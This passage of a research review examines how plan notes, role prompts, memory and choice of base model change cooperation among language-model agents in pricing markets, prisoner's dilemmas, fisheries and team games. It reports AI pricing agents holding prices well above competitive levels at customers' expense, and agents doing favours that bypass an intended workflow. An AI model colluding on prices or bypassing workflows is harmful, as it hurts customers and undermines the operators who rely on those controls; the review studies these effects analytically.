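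Mixing models didn't reliably make markets more competitive. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. On Lee's main test, none of the seven individual mixtures differed significantly from its component models after correction for multiple comparisons, so the high index for Gemini with Claude needs to be replicated.

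Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that some differences between sellers lower prices more than others. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents with long horizons priced 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one of them had only immediate profit as its objective, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. It was still 21% when a 32-billion-parameter model was paired with a 14-billion-parameter one, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

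### Plans that keep a bad price in place

In Lee's markets, the agents' notes closely matched their behaviour. "Hold" or "maintain" appeared in the notes of Gemini and Claude agents in more than 90% of periods, and after period 30 Gemini agents changed their prices in only 8% of periods and Claude agents in only 3%. "Undercut" appeared in 68% of DeepSeek's notes, and DeepSeek agents kept adjusting their prices. An agent that reads its own instruction to hold in every prompt may well keep holding its price. But Lee treats the notes as descriptions and never ran the markets without them, so the agents might have held their prices anyway.

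In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the agents stayed at their opening price of 3.00, which hurt both them and their customers. Each agent earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. This was wrong, because by Lee's demand formula, an agent that cut its price to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have raised its profit for that period from about 0.03 to 0.49.

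More often, the sellers gain and only outsiders lose. In the markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents, customers were about as badly off as under a monopoly. A cooperation rate that counted only the sellers' choices would make this group look like one of the most successful in the experiment.

The sellers' owners do not have to intend any of this. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered no. Reading the notes may not reveal the problem either, because explicit talk of price wars was rare in the study's GPT-4 runs.

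### Notes in a team with a common goal

Plan notes serve a different purpose when agents share a goal. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, mine, craft and fight as a team. Some tasks require several agents to act on the same target in the same step. In others, one agent starts a job and a teammate has to finish it within a short time. No agent has to give up a private gain, so the difficulty is in working out who should do what and when.

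An agent in ALEM normally has a private scratchpad, a channel for messaging its teammates and a record of its last eight observations and actions. Tessera and colleagues removed the scratchpad, communication and reasoning in turn at the hardest setting. They couldn't switch Gemini's reasoning off completely, so they set it to the lowest level available. The scores are percentages of the maximum reward for coordinated tasks and for all other tasks.

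| Removed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, coordination | Gemini 3.1 Pro, other tasks | Gemma 4 31B, coordination | Gemma 4 31B, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Communication | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Scratchpad | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Communication mattered most when agents had to coordinate their actions. A seller can carry out a private plan to hold its price, and its rivals will see the result. But a plan for two agents to strike the same rock in the same step works only if both know about it.

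Removing the scratchpad lowered Gemini's coordination score by 4.4 points and Gemma's by only 0.2, possibly because the two models used their scratchpads differently. Across all three difficulty levels, 69% of Gemini's entries contained an ordered plan, sometimes with an action for each coming turn, compared with 32% of Gemma's. Gemma mostly wrote one-line summaries of coordinates and status that its next observation would repeat, so taking away the scratchpad removed little information.

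The size of Gemini's drop is uncertain because its normal score comes from only ten runs and has a 95% confidence interval of 13.5 to 21.5. Its score without a scratchpad is just below that range.

The components also depend on each other. When Tessera and colleagues reduced Gemini's reasoning, its average scratchpad entry shrank from 207 to 69 characters, and plans with numbered turns almost vanished. The 7.8-point drop in the reasoning row therefore includes some of the effect of losing plans.

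Without reasoning, Gemma instead wrote longer notes, and the share of notes containing forward-looking words such as "will" and "next" doubled from 37% to 74%. But its coordination score fell, so writing about the future did not make up for the lost reasoning. Liu and colleagues had much better results when they fine-tuned a model on forward-looking reasoning, but nearly all of their training examples ended in cooperation, which may also explain the improvement.

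### Separating planning from memory

Writing a plan makes the agent think ahead before it acts, and reading the plan later gives it a memory. Either could affect cooperation, but most experiments change both together or only the memory. Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds the agents saw and gave them no separate notes. Zhu and colleagues removed stored reflections and may also have removed the agents' private record of past rounds. Tonini and Galke used a planner and an evaluator in every tournament, so they have no comparison without plans.

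Fish and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of writing notes from the effect of rereading them, in a market with only one seller. GPT-4 wrote plans and insights in every period, but in some versions the scaffold erased one or both files before the next period. The market history always stayed in the prompt. The agent settled on the best price in all 12 runs with both files, in 11 without the plans, in all 12 without the insights and in 6 without either. Because the agent wrote both files in every version, the drop from 12 to 6 measures the effect of rereading them. Keeping either file worked about as well as keeping both, which suggests that the agent needed some record of its own thinking more than a plan in particular.

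This result comes from a single seller, so it can't show whether notes help rivals keep prices high. The same approach could test this with two sellers and three versions of the agent: one that writes no plan, one that writes a plan but never sees it again, and one that writes a plan and reads it in the next period. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of writing a plan, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of rereading it.

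## Do role prompts steer agents in the intended direction?

Designers write role prompts, unlike plan notes, which agents write themselves. Some role prompts name a disposition, such as "You are cooperative." Others describe the agent's relations with other agents, give it a demographic identity or specify how it should bargain. Designers usually want a particular behaviour from these prompts, but the model still has to infer which action fits the description.

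### Cooperative and selfish agents

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested two dispositions in 10,000 prisoner's dilemma games. In each game, two copies of the same model played ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds in advance. Each agent's prompt also included either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish.", and agents did not see their partner's line. The experimenters ran ten games for every combination of five commercial models, five languages, ten payoff scales and the four possible pairings of dispositions.

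The prompt describes a criminal interrogation and gives the outcomes as penalties. In the English version, each agent's goal is to minimize its total penalty. The table shows an agent's penalty at the standard scale.

| Agent's choice | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 6 | 0 |
| Option B | 10 | 2 |

Option A is defection, because it gives the agent a lower penalty whatever the partner does. Option B is cooperation, because both agents do better if both choose B than if both choose A.

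To change the payoff scale, the experimenters multiplied every penalty by the same number, λ, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. Mutual cooperation then cost each agent anything from 0.02 to 2,000. In standard game theory, this should make no difference. Defecting saves 4λ against a defector and 2λ against a cooperator, so it is the better choice in a single round for any positive λ, and mutual cooperation still beats mutual defection. Even in an open-ended game with a grim partner, the threshold for cooperating would stay the same, because λ cancels out:

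δ ≥ (2λ − 0)/(6λ − 0) = 1/3

The change is like stating the same prices in cents instead of dollars. The argument assumes that the agent cares only about the penalties. The story and the disposition don't scale with λ, so an agent that also gave them some fixed weight could reasonably behave differently when the penalties were tiny.

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the scale. Grok 4.20 changed the most, from 27% at the smallest scale to 91% at twice the standard scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37% and 45%. Grok's cooperation varied by 76 percentage points in the first round, before it had seen any of its partner's moves.

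The scale also changed the effect of the disposition. The next table gives the cooperation rate with the cooperative prompt minus the rate with the selfish prompt, in percentage points, so a positive number means the prompts worked as intended. At the two smallest scales, no penalty in the prompt was larger than 1.

| Model | Two smallest scales | Eight larger scales |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
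| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Claude and Gemini followed the disposition in their prompt, cooperative or selfish, at larger scales but did the opposite at the two smallest. GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more with the selfish prompt at small scales, but the prompt had no clear effect at larger ones. Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more with the selfish prompt at every scale. Over all scales, Qwen3 cooperated 7% of the time with the cooperative prompt and 80% with the selfish one. The 95% intervals extend at most about 5 points to either side, so chance can't explain effects this large.

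### Why "selfish" agents cooperated more

Han and colleagues think the crime story is the most likely reason Qwen3 and Grok reversed the instruction. A "cooperative" suspect could be one who stands by a partner or one who helps the police, and the names "Option A" and "Option B" don't indicate which meaning applies.

A model could also produce this reversal by mistaking the penalties for rewards. Option B would then earn it more whatever its partner did (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but both players would earn more if both chose A (6 each instead of 2). The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the options would have swapped roles. A selfish player would choose B and a cooperative player might choose A. Qwen3 mostly followed this pattern. Han and colleagues checked that the recorded penalties matched the agents' choices, but not that the models understood the game. Every prompt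 contained both the story and the penalties, so the design can't rule out either explanation or tell them apart.

The wording of the goal differs between languages. In Arabic and Chinese, the prompts list penalties but the agent is told to maximise its reward, which could lead it to make this mistake. This wording can't be the main cause of Qwen3's reversal, because each language makes up only a fifth of the games. Even if the effect were −100 points in both Arabic and Chinese, the other three languages would have to average about −85 at the small scales and −46 at the larger ones to produce the figures in the table. Claude's reversal at small scales is much weaker, so Arabic and Chinese could in principle account for all of it.

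Option A was always defection, so a model that tended to choose A because of its name or position would look uncooperative. This bias alone would affect both dispositions alike and would not reverse the difference between them. It could still distort the overall cooperation rates, and the experimenters never swapped the labels to check for it. Affonso avoided this problem by randomising the option names.

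These four features were the same at every scale, so none of them alone can explain why Claude and Gemini reversed only at small scales. The effect changed abruptly between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.25, from −23 to +21 points for Claude and from −58 to +12 for Gemini. Decimal points in the penalties did not cause the reversal, because the penalties at λ = 0.25 (0.5, 1.5 and 2.5) contain them too.

Han and colleagues suggest that the fixed text may matter more when the penalties are tiny. If the models read "cooperative" as intended, this greater influence should have strengthened the word's intended effect. The effect would reverse only if something else, such as the crime story, led them to misread the word. Running the same games without the story would test whether it is responsible.

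The prompt's flaws did not mislead every model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played the same games and followed the disposition throughout, with an effect of +58 points at the small scales and +68 at the larger ones. The researchers report its results separately because it was a preview version.

Every agent had either a "selfish" or a "cooperative" disposition and none had neither, so the figures don't show how much each disposition changed a model's behavior. The word "selfish" may have raised Qwen3's cooperation, "cooperative" may have lowered it, or both may have happened.

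In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), four models generated strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and the attitudes had the intended effect in all four. Aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative ones 3% of the time for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30% for Claude 4.6 and 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cooperative strategies cooperated with each other at least 99% of the time. But neutral strategies also cooperated with each other 88% of the time for GPT-5.4 Mini and almost always for the other three models, so a cooperative attitude had little room to increase cooperation.

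### Friends and enemies at the fishery

A relational prompt tells an agent about its relationships with particular other agents. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added such prompts to GovSim's fishery. In one version, the prompt gave an attitude score for each pair of agents, explained that scores range from −1 (hostility) to 1 (affection), and told the agent to consider these attitudes in all its decisions. Other versions described how far the agents trusted each other's statements, or how they responded to each other's proposals ("influence"). Every agent could see all the relations.

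The researchers gave each condition a score out of 100. Survival time, the share of runs that lasted all 12 months, and avoidance of overfishing each made up a quarter of the score, while total catch and equality each made up an eighth. The table shows the score with only positive relations minus the score with only negative ones. Each condition had five runs with groups of three agents.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
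|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81.4 | +80.7 | +82.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +68.4 | +39.0 | +78.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +36.8 | +36.5 | +38.1 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +24.7 | +50.2 | −21.1 |

Ten of the 12 differences were clearly positive. The other two, Qwen's results for attitude and influence, were too noisy to show a direction. Relational prompts mostly worked as intended, though this is easier to achieve when the prompt explicitly tells agents to act on the relations it describes.

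Most of GPT-4.1's gap between friendly and hostile groups probably comes from hostile relations lowering scores rather than friendly relations raising them. In groups of five, it scored about the same with positive relations as with no relational text, and its hostile groups of three must have scored below 20, since the maximum is 100. Llama gained substantially from positive relations in several set-ups, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen gained in some and lost in others.

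In 11 of 12 comparisons, telling agents that all their relations were neutral led to a lower score than leaving out the relational text. Agents may have taken a relation score of 0 to mean indifference, or the extra text may have distracted them from managing the lake. In either case, a neutral role prompt is a poor substitute for no role prompt.

In some groups of five, the prompt described only four of the ten pairs of agents, although all the agents could talk to each other. With Llama and positive influence, the gain over no relational text was 41.0 points when the four pairs formed a chain, 27.2 when they formed a star and 0.3 when they formed a tree. Shen and colleagues conclude that it matters which pairs the prompt describes. But each condition had only five runs, and the 95% intervals for Llama's results in the table are nearly 60 points wide, so the differences between these networks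 could be due to chance.

Positive relations can make agents agree too readily. The researchers also had teams of three models debate multiple-choice questions. In one team of open-weight models that initially disagreed, final answers were unanimous 34% of the time under negative influence and 77% under positive influence. Unanimous wrong answers rose from 11% to 32%, so almost half of the additional agreement was on a wrong answer.

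### Demographic identities

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave agents demographic personas in games where nobody has a reason to defect. Two agents each name something, such as a city. In one version, both win if their answers match, and in the other, both win if their answers differ.

Without personas, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time when they had to match and 27% of the time when they had to differ. The figures were 53% and 9% for pairs of different models, and 31% and 4% for pairs of people. Language models were therefore better than people at matching but worse at differing.

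The researchers tried to make the agents more varied by giving them personas based on 50 of the human participants. Each persona gave an age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and level of education, and the agent had to stay in character throughout. Across all pairs of the 14 models in this test, personas made agents worse at matching and no better at differing.

Personas may harm matching because they direct each model toward what one particular teacher would say, and the agents had no information about their partner's persona. Models normally match by choosing an answer that others will also find obvious. They chose 1 about 6% of the time when they could name any positive number, but 79% of the time when they had to match. The persona prompts also described the partner as "another person" instead of another language model, but that change had no significant effect when tested alone.

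A more direct instruction did help agents give different answers. Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time, and different models agreed 4% of the time.

### Warm and dominant negotiators

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied role prompts written for negotiating agents by 253 competition participants from more than 50 countries. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. In two others, a landlord and tenant or a recruiter and job candidate had several issues to settle, and both sides could gain by trading concessions.

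GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised warmth, which the researchers define as friendliness, empathy and understanding of the other side's interests. To check these scores, one researcher independently rated some of the prompts. The researchers then used a regression to predict each agent's results from its warmth and dominance scores.

Warmer agents reached more deals in both types of negotiation, and their counterparts rated the experience more highly. When there were several issues to trade, warmer agents also earned more points and created more value for the two sides combined, mainly because fewer of their negotiations failed. In negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and more dominant agents claimed more value.

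A warm agent that rarely walks out will close some deals on poor terms that a colder agent would have abandoned. Those deals lower its average even if it bargains just as hard in every other negotiation, so a lower average does not by itself show that warm agents give too much away.

These links are all correlational, because the participants chose what to write. Warm prompts may also have been clearer or more thorough, and the regression included no measure of either. The winning agent, for instance, combined a standard framework for preparing a negotiation with techniques specific to AI. To isolate warmth, Vaccaro and colleagues would have to add or remove only the warm sentences in the same prompts and rerun the negotiations. All the agents used the same base model, so differences between models can't explain the results, but the results may not apply to other models.

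### What a role prompt leaves to the model

A role prompt describes the agent, but the model has to infer which action the description implies. "You are cooperative" doesn't specify with whom, so in a story about suspects and police, the agent may cooperate with the police instead of the other suspect, the reverse of the intended effect. An instruction that specifies the action, like the sustainable limit in GovSim's universalization prompt, leaves less room for misinterpretation.

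The effect of a role description also depends on the weight the model gives it relative to the rest of the prompt. Designers can't remove this dependence on the model by leaving the role out, because the agent's behavior then follows the model's default tendencies, which Affonso found to vary widely between models.

Telling an agent to be "cooperative" or "selfish" also doesn't tell it how to respond to its partner's moves, and those responses sustain cooperation in a repeated game. In the games of Han and colleagues, Claude was 24 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected. Qwen3, given the same two dispositions, was about 10 percentage points less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. A designer who wants an agent to return cooperation and resist exploitation therefore has to write that rule into the prompt.

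## Do the effects hold when the base model changes?

Designers often use a different base model from the one in the experiment they rely on, and those who use the same one will have to switch when its developer withdraws it. A new version of a model can reverse an effect. In Han and colleagues' games with the smallest payoffs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cooperated 58 percentage points more often with a cooperative role prompt than with a selfish one, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated 46 points less often with the cooperative prompt.

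### Three grades of stability

At a minimum, a designer needs an effect to keep the same sign, so that a component that raises cooperation in one model also raises it in another. To judge whether the component is worth using, the designer also needs the effect to be similar in size. Someone choosing between several scaffolds needs their ranking to stay the same, so that the best one for the old model is still the best for the new one. Effect sizes can change greatly without altering the ranking, and the ranking can change even when every scaffold raises cooperation in both models.

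The difference between two models' scaffold effects is an interaction. For models A and B,

interaction = (A with − A without) − (B with − B without)

where each term is a cooperation rate with or without the component. If the cooperative prompt counts as "with" and the selfish one as "without", the interaction for the two Flash-Lite models is 58 − (−46) = 104 points.

Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a scaffold effect, because it depends on four rates instead of two, and chance affects each one. With 100 independent trials per rate and rates near 50%, the standard error is 5 points for a single rate, about 7 for a scaffold effect and 10 for an interaction. Two models' effects would have to differ by about 20 points to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. Many of the cooperation experiments ran each condition only three or five times. A significant effect in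 one model and a nonsignificant effect in another are also not enough to show that the effects differ, since the two estimates may still be close together.

### Ceilings and floors

The size of an effect in percentage points depends on the model's starting cooperation rate. Suppose a component lowers the log-odds of cooperation by 2 in each of three models. The log-odds of a cooperation rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. The same change in log-odds can reduce the three cooperation rates by very different numbers of percentage points.

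| Rate without the component | Rate with it | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 76% | 20 |
| 50% | 12% | 38 |
| 3% | 0.4% | 2.6 |

The same problem affects real comparisons. In the trust game that Liu and colleagues used, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation fell by 85 percentage points when its history grew from 2 to 80 rounds. GPT-OSS-20B started at 28.7% cooperation, so it could fall by at most 28.7 points. The larger model's bigger fall therefore doesn't show that it was more sensitive to a long history.

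In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, the gap was 3 points for the DeepSeek pair and 4 for the Claude pair, compared with 79 for the OpenAI pair. In log-odds, with half a trial added to each count to avoid infinite values, the gap is about −2 for both DeepSeek and Claude and about −4.5 for OpenAI. But the margin of error for DeepSeek and Claude is about ±3 each, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to one as large as OpenAI's.

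A ceiling can also hide an effect by changing the history the agents see. When copies of a model always cooperate with each other, that history contains no defections, so making it longer cannot show how they would respond to a defection.

Percentage points can be more useful than log-odds to a designer, who cares how often agents cooperate. A fall from 96% to 76% usually matters more than a fall from 3% to 0.4%. But if a component really raises cooperation in one model and lowers it in another, the models respond differently on any scale, because changing the scale can't turn a rise into a fall.

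### The components side by side

The table compares the main results by component. Its rows come, in order, from Liu and colleagues, Li and Shirado, Affonso, Zhu and colleagues, Curvo and colleagues, Tessera and colleagues, and Han and colleagues.

| Change | Models | Lowest and highest effect | Does the sign hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 rounds of history instead of 2, public goods game | 7 | −71 and 0 points | Yes, apart from two models that stayed near 100% |
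| Reasoning version instead of ordinary version, prisoner's dilemma | 4 pairs | −93 and −3 points | Yes, but three pairs also differ in training |
| Thinking on instead of off in the same model, ten games | 2 | −2 and about 0 points | Too close to zero to tell |
| Reflection on past rounds, gossip game | 8 | −38 and +73 points | No |
| Universalization prompt, fishery | 12 | 0 and +11 months of survival | Yes, apart from five models at the floor or ceiling |
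| Private scratchpad, team game | 2 | +0.2 and +4.4 points of coordination score | Too close to zero to tell for one model |
| Cooperative instead of selfish role prompt, larger payoffs | 5 | −68 and +22 points | No |

In most rows, effect sizes vary widely between models. The direction of the effect is more consistent for long histories and the universalization prompt than for reflection and role prompts. The scratchpad row comes closest to comparing plan notes across models, but it measures teamwork towards a shared goal. The market test that erased agents' notes used only one model.

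Another experiment suggests that the effect of memory can also change direction between models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured how often agents did favours for each other in CooperBench, a setting where such help can bypass the intended workflow. When agents had their full interaction history rather than none, the rate rose from 71% to 87.5% for a Gemini model, fell from 61% to 56% for a GPT model, and barely changed for a DeepSeek model. Each condition had only 20 runs, so the fall for GPT could be due to chance.

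Averaging over models can hide these differences. When Han and colleagues changed the payoff scale, the gap between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rates ranged from 8 to 64 points across the five models. The gap in the five-model average was only 15 points, because some models cooperated more at scales where others cooperated less. Differences in how the models responded to the scale accounted for three times as much variance as the response they shared.

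### Testing for interactions directly

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) tested whether the same instructions help both an ordinary model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Each model answered eight questions about Hotelling's model of competition, in which two firms choose locations and then prices. The models answered with no extra instruction and with each of four instructions, and GPT-5.2 marked all 720 answers out of 10. The table shows how much each instruction changed the average mark.

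| Instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to an analytical framework before solving | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| State principles, then make predictions, then decide | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Find and resolve contradictions | −0.27 | −0.76 |
| Argue against your own conclusion, then defend or revise it | −0.57 | −1.47 |

The instruction to commit to a framework raised the ordinary model's marks and lowered the reasoning model's, while the instruction to reason in phases had the opposite effect. The difference between the models was statistically significant for both instructions. That doesn't establish the effect on each model separately, and a gain of 0.21 points on a ten-point scale could still be due to chance. The best option differed between the models, but arguing against their own conclusions lowered both models' marks the most.

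Which model scored higher also depended on the instruction. GPT-5-mini scored 0.3 higher with no extra instruction, but GPT-4.1-mini scored about 0.5 higher when both had to commit to a framework. However, these scores measure how well the models answered strategy questions, and a model that answers them better doesn't necessarily cooperate more. Singh tested only two models, both from the same company.

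A component's effect can also depend on the rest of the scaffold. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), Ming Liu tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, scored from 0 to 1. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, adding structured reasoning to an agent that had only tools lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to an agent that had tools, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254.

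The effects also changed with the size of the model. Adding any one of planning, memory, structured reasoning or reflection to an agent that had only tools lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter model but raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter version.

The evidence for these reversals is weak because each combination was run only once. Ming Liu repeated 16 combinations ten times with the smaller model. In these repeats, the agent with only tools averaged 0.233, down from 0.284 in the single run, and reflection was the only single addition that still lowered its score significantly, by 0.04. The combination that had scored 0.254 averaged 0.170. None of the 20 largest reversals was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

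A formula that gives each component a fixed effect, whatever else is in the scaffold, explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. Most of that is due to tools, so it is not strong evidence against interactions. By my calculation from the published scores, whether an agent has tools explains about 86% of the variation on its own, partly because agents without tools also lacked the command for submitting an answer. Fixed effects for the other four components explain only about 40% of what is left. The remainder could be due to interactions, chance or both.

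### A large study with small average effects

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found more stability. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether models refuse the right requests.

ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, lowered the average share of safe answers by 0.8 points. A scaffold that used an extra call to criticise the first answer lowered it by the same amount. Map-reduce, which splits a question into parts for separate calls and then combines the results, was the exception and lowered the share by 7.3 points.

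Part of that drop came from a change in question format, because map-reduce usually removed the multiple-choice options from the parts it sent to separate calls. In a smaller experiment, Gringras included the full question in every call, and the effect nearly vanished. The number of safe or correct answers to multiple-choice questions was 772 of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. For open-ended questions, it was 837 with the scaffold and 843 without it.

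Chain-of-thought prompting also had a small effect, changing five models' accuracy on 200 safety questions by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. That is far less than the 63-point fall in GPT-4o's cooperation in the public goods game. This may be because most of the safety questions have a fixed correct answer, while the right choice in a social dilemma depends on the agent's goal.

The small average effects are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. The ReAct agents used a tool in only 24% of the runs with the relevant data, and in the rest the scaffold called the model only once. The critic's average effect includes both a 4-point gain in accuracy on the truthfulness questions and a 17-point loss on bias questions whose answer was in the text.

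The effect of map-reduce on the sycophancy questions also differed by model. It lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 for Llama 4, so the two effects differed by 35.6 points. The agents in these tests had no partners whose responses could amplify a small change.

### Are stronger models less sensitive?

If stronger models need less help, scaffold effects should shrink as models improve. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered this prediction and tested it on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks involving web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace ran five models in each of three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a scaffold that wrote a plan before a fresh call carried it out, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

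The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst scaffold for the three Anthropic models. It leaves out runs affected by a software fault.

| Model, from least to most capable | Level 1 (easier tasks) | Level 2 (harder tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

The prediction held on the easier tasks but failed on the harder ones, where Opus scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with a planner, actor and rater. Tools may explain part of that gap, since the ReAct agents had a different kind of web access and no text editor. The ranking of scaffolds also changed between models. On the easier tasks, writing the full plan first gave Haiku its lowest score, 23%, and GPT-5.5 its highest, 85%.

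In one cooperative task, clear instructions on how to collaborate seem to have helped larger models more than smaller ones, the opposite of the predicted pattern. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* used Collab-Overcooked, a cooking game with a shared goal. Larger models did better than smaller ones when the scaffold included these instructions, but this no longer held without them.

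Ming Liu's results fit the prediction better, because Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 with anywhere from one to all five components. None of these experiments used a social dilemma, so they don't show whether scaffold effects on cooperation shrink as models improve.

### Why models respond differently

Singh argues that a scaffold helps when it supplies something the model lacks and hurts when it duplicates what the model already does. A reasoning model already works through a problem before it answers, so making it commit to a framework first may interfere. The reflection results for o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode also fit this idea.

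But a prompt to reason in phases is also an instruction about how to reason, and it helped GPT-5-mini. Singh answers that phases organise the model's own reasoning instead of duplicating it. Because this explanation can fit either result after the fact, researchers need to test it by predicting the effects of new scaffolds in advance. Duplicated reasoning also can't be the only reason scaffold effects differ between models, because they differed among Starace's five models, which all ran with reasoning off.

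Another explanation is that weaker models need more help. Most of the fishery results with the universalization prompt fit this, but the two Llama-2 models gained nothing from it, and reasoning in phases lowered GPT-4.1-mini's scores. The models that gain most may be capable enough to use a component but not to do the task well without it. Which models those are would depend on the task, which could explain why Opus needed the right scaffold only on GAIA's harder tasks.

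Training may explain better than ability why two models respond to the same role prompt in opposite ways, because developers can train models towards different defaults. Zhu and colleagues saw different defaults when they lowered the present value of a point in the next round from 0.99 to 0.1, too little to make helping worthwhile for a self-interested agent. DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode went from always helping to never helping, while GPT-4o mini helped every time. A component that draws attention to future payoffs could change DeepSeek's choice but would probably make little difference to GPT-4o mini's.

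The most direct evidence that training matters comes from the Mistral-7B model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on forward-looking reasoning. In the public goods game, increasing the history from two to 80 rounds lowered the original model's contributions by 25 points, while the fine-tuned model's contributions stayed at 99.9%. This could be a ceiling effect, because an equal fall in log-odds would have lowered the fine-tuned model's contributions only from 99.9% to 99.7%.

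This problem does not arise in the trust game, where the longer history lowered the original model's cooperation by 3 points and raised the fine-tuned model's by 8. The two models were the same size and used the same scaffold, so a change in training alone can reverse a scaffold's effect.

Effects may carry over better between models when a change gives agents a new reason to cooperate instead of a new way to think about the choice. Gossip gave agents such a reason in the donation game, and it raised cooperation in all eight models, by 52 to 100 points. In every model, adding gossip raised cooperation at least as much as adding reflection did. In a simulated market, the share of high-quality products also rose for all eight models when buyers posted public reviews. The increase ranged from 1 point for o4-mini, whose share was already 82%, to 88 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode.

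## Do the effects survive new wording, partners and situations?

Designers who keep an experiment's base model will still write their own prompts. Their agents will meet partners that aren't copies of themselves, and the task will seldom be a ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

### One persona in three formats

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much the format of a role prompt matters. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both had the persona of a strategic player trying to maximise its long-term payoff. The experimenters wrote this persona as a paragraph ("plain"), a bullet list ("descriptive") or a table, and ran each condition 30 times.

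GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph format and 23.0% with the bullet list. The table shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points, when each format replaced the paragraph.

| Model | Bullet list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

All of these changes were statistically significant except GPT-5.2's 1.2-point change. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a position paper published in May, had already reported a 76-point gap for GPT-5.2. Both papers come from the same team and use the same set-up, so neither is an independent replication of the other.

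The researchers treat the three personas as equivalent, but the paragraph and the bullet list differ in wording as well as layout. The paragraph describes a participant "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" and ends with an instruction to seek an advantage "while staying competitive". The bullet list makes each part a separate command, including "Stay strategic and competitive". A reader could see one main goal in the paragraph but four equal goals in the list. An agent that weighs competitiveness as heavily as its long-term payoff has more reason to defect.

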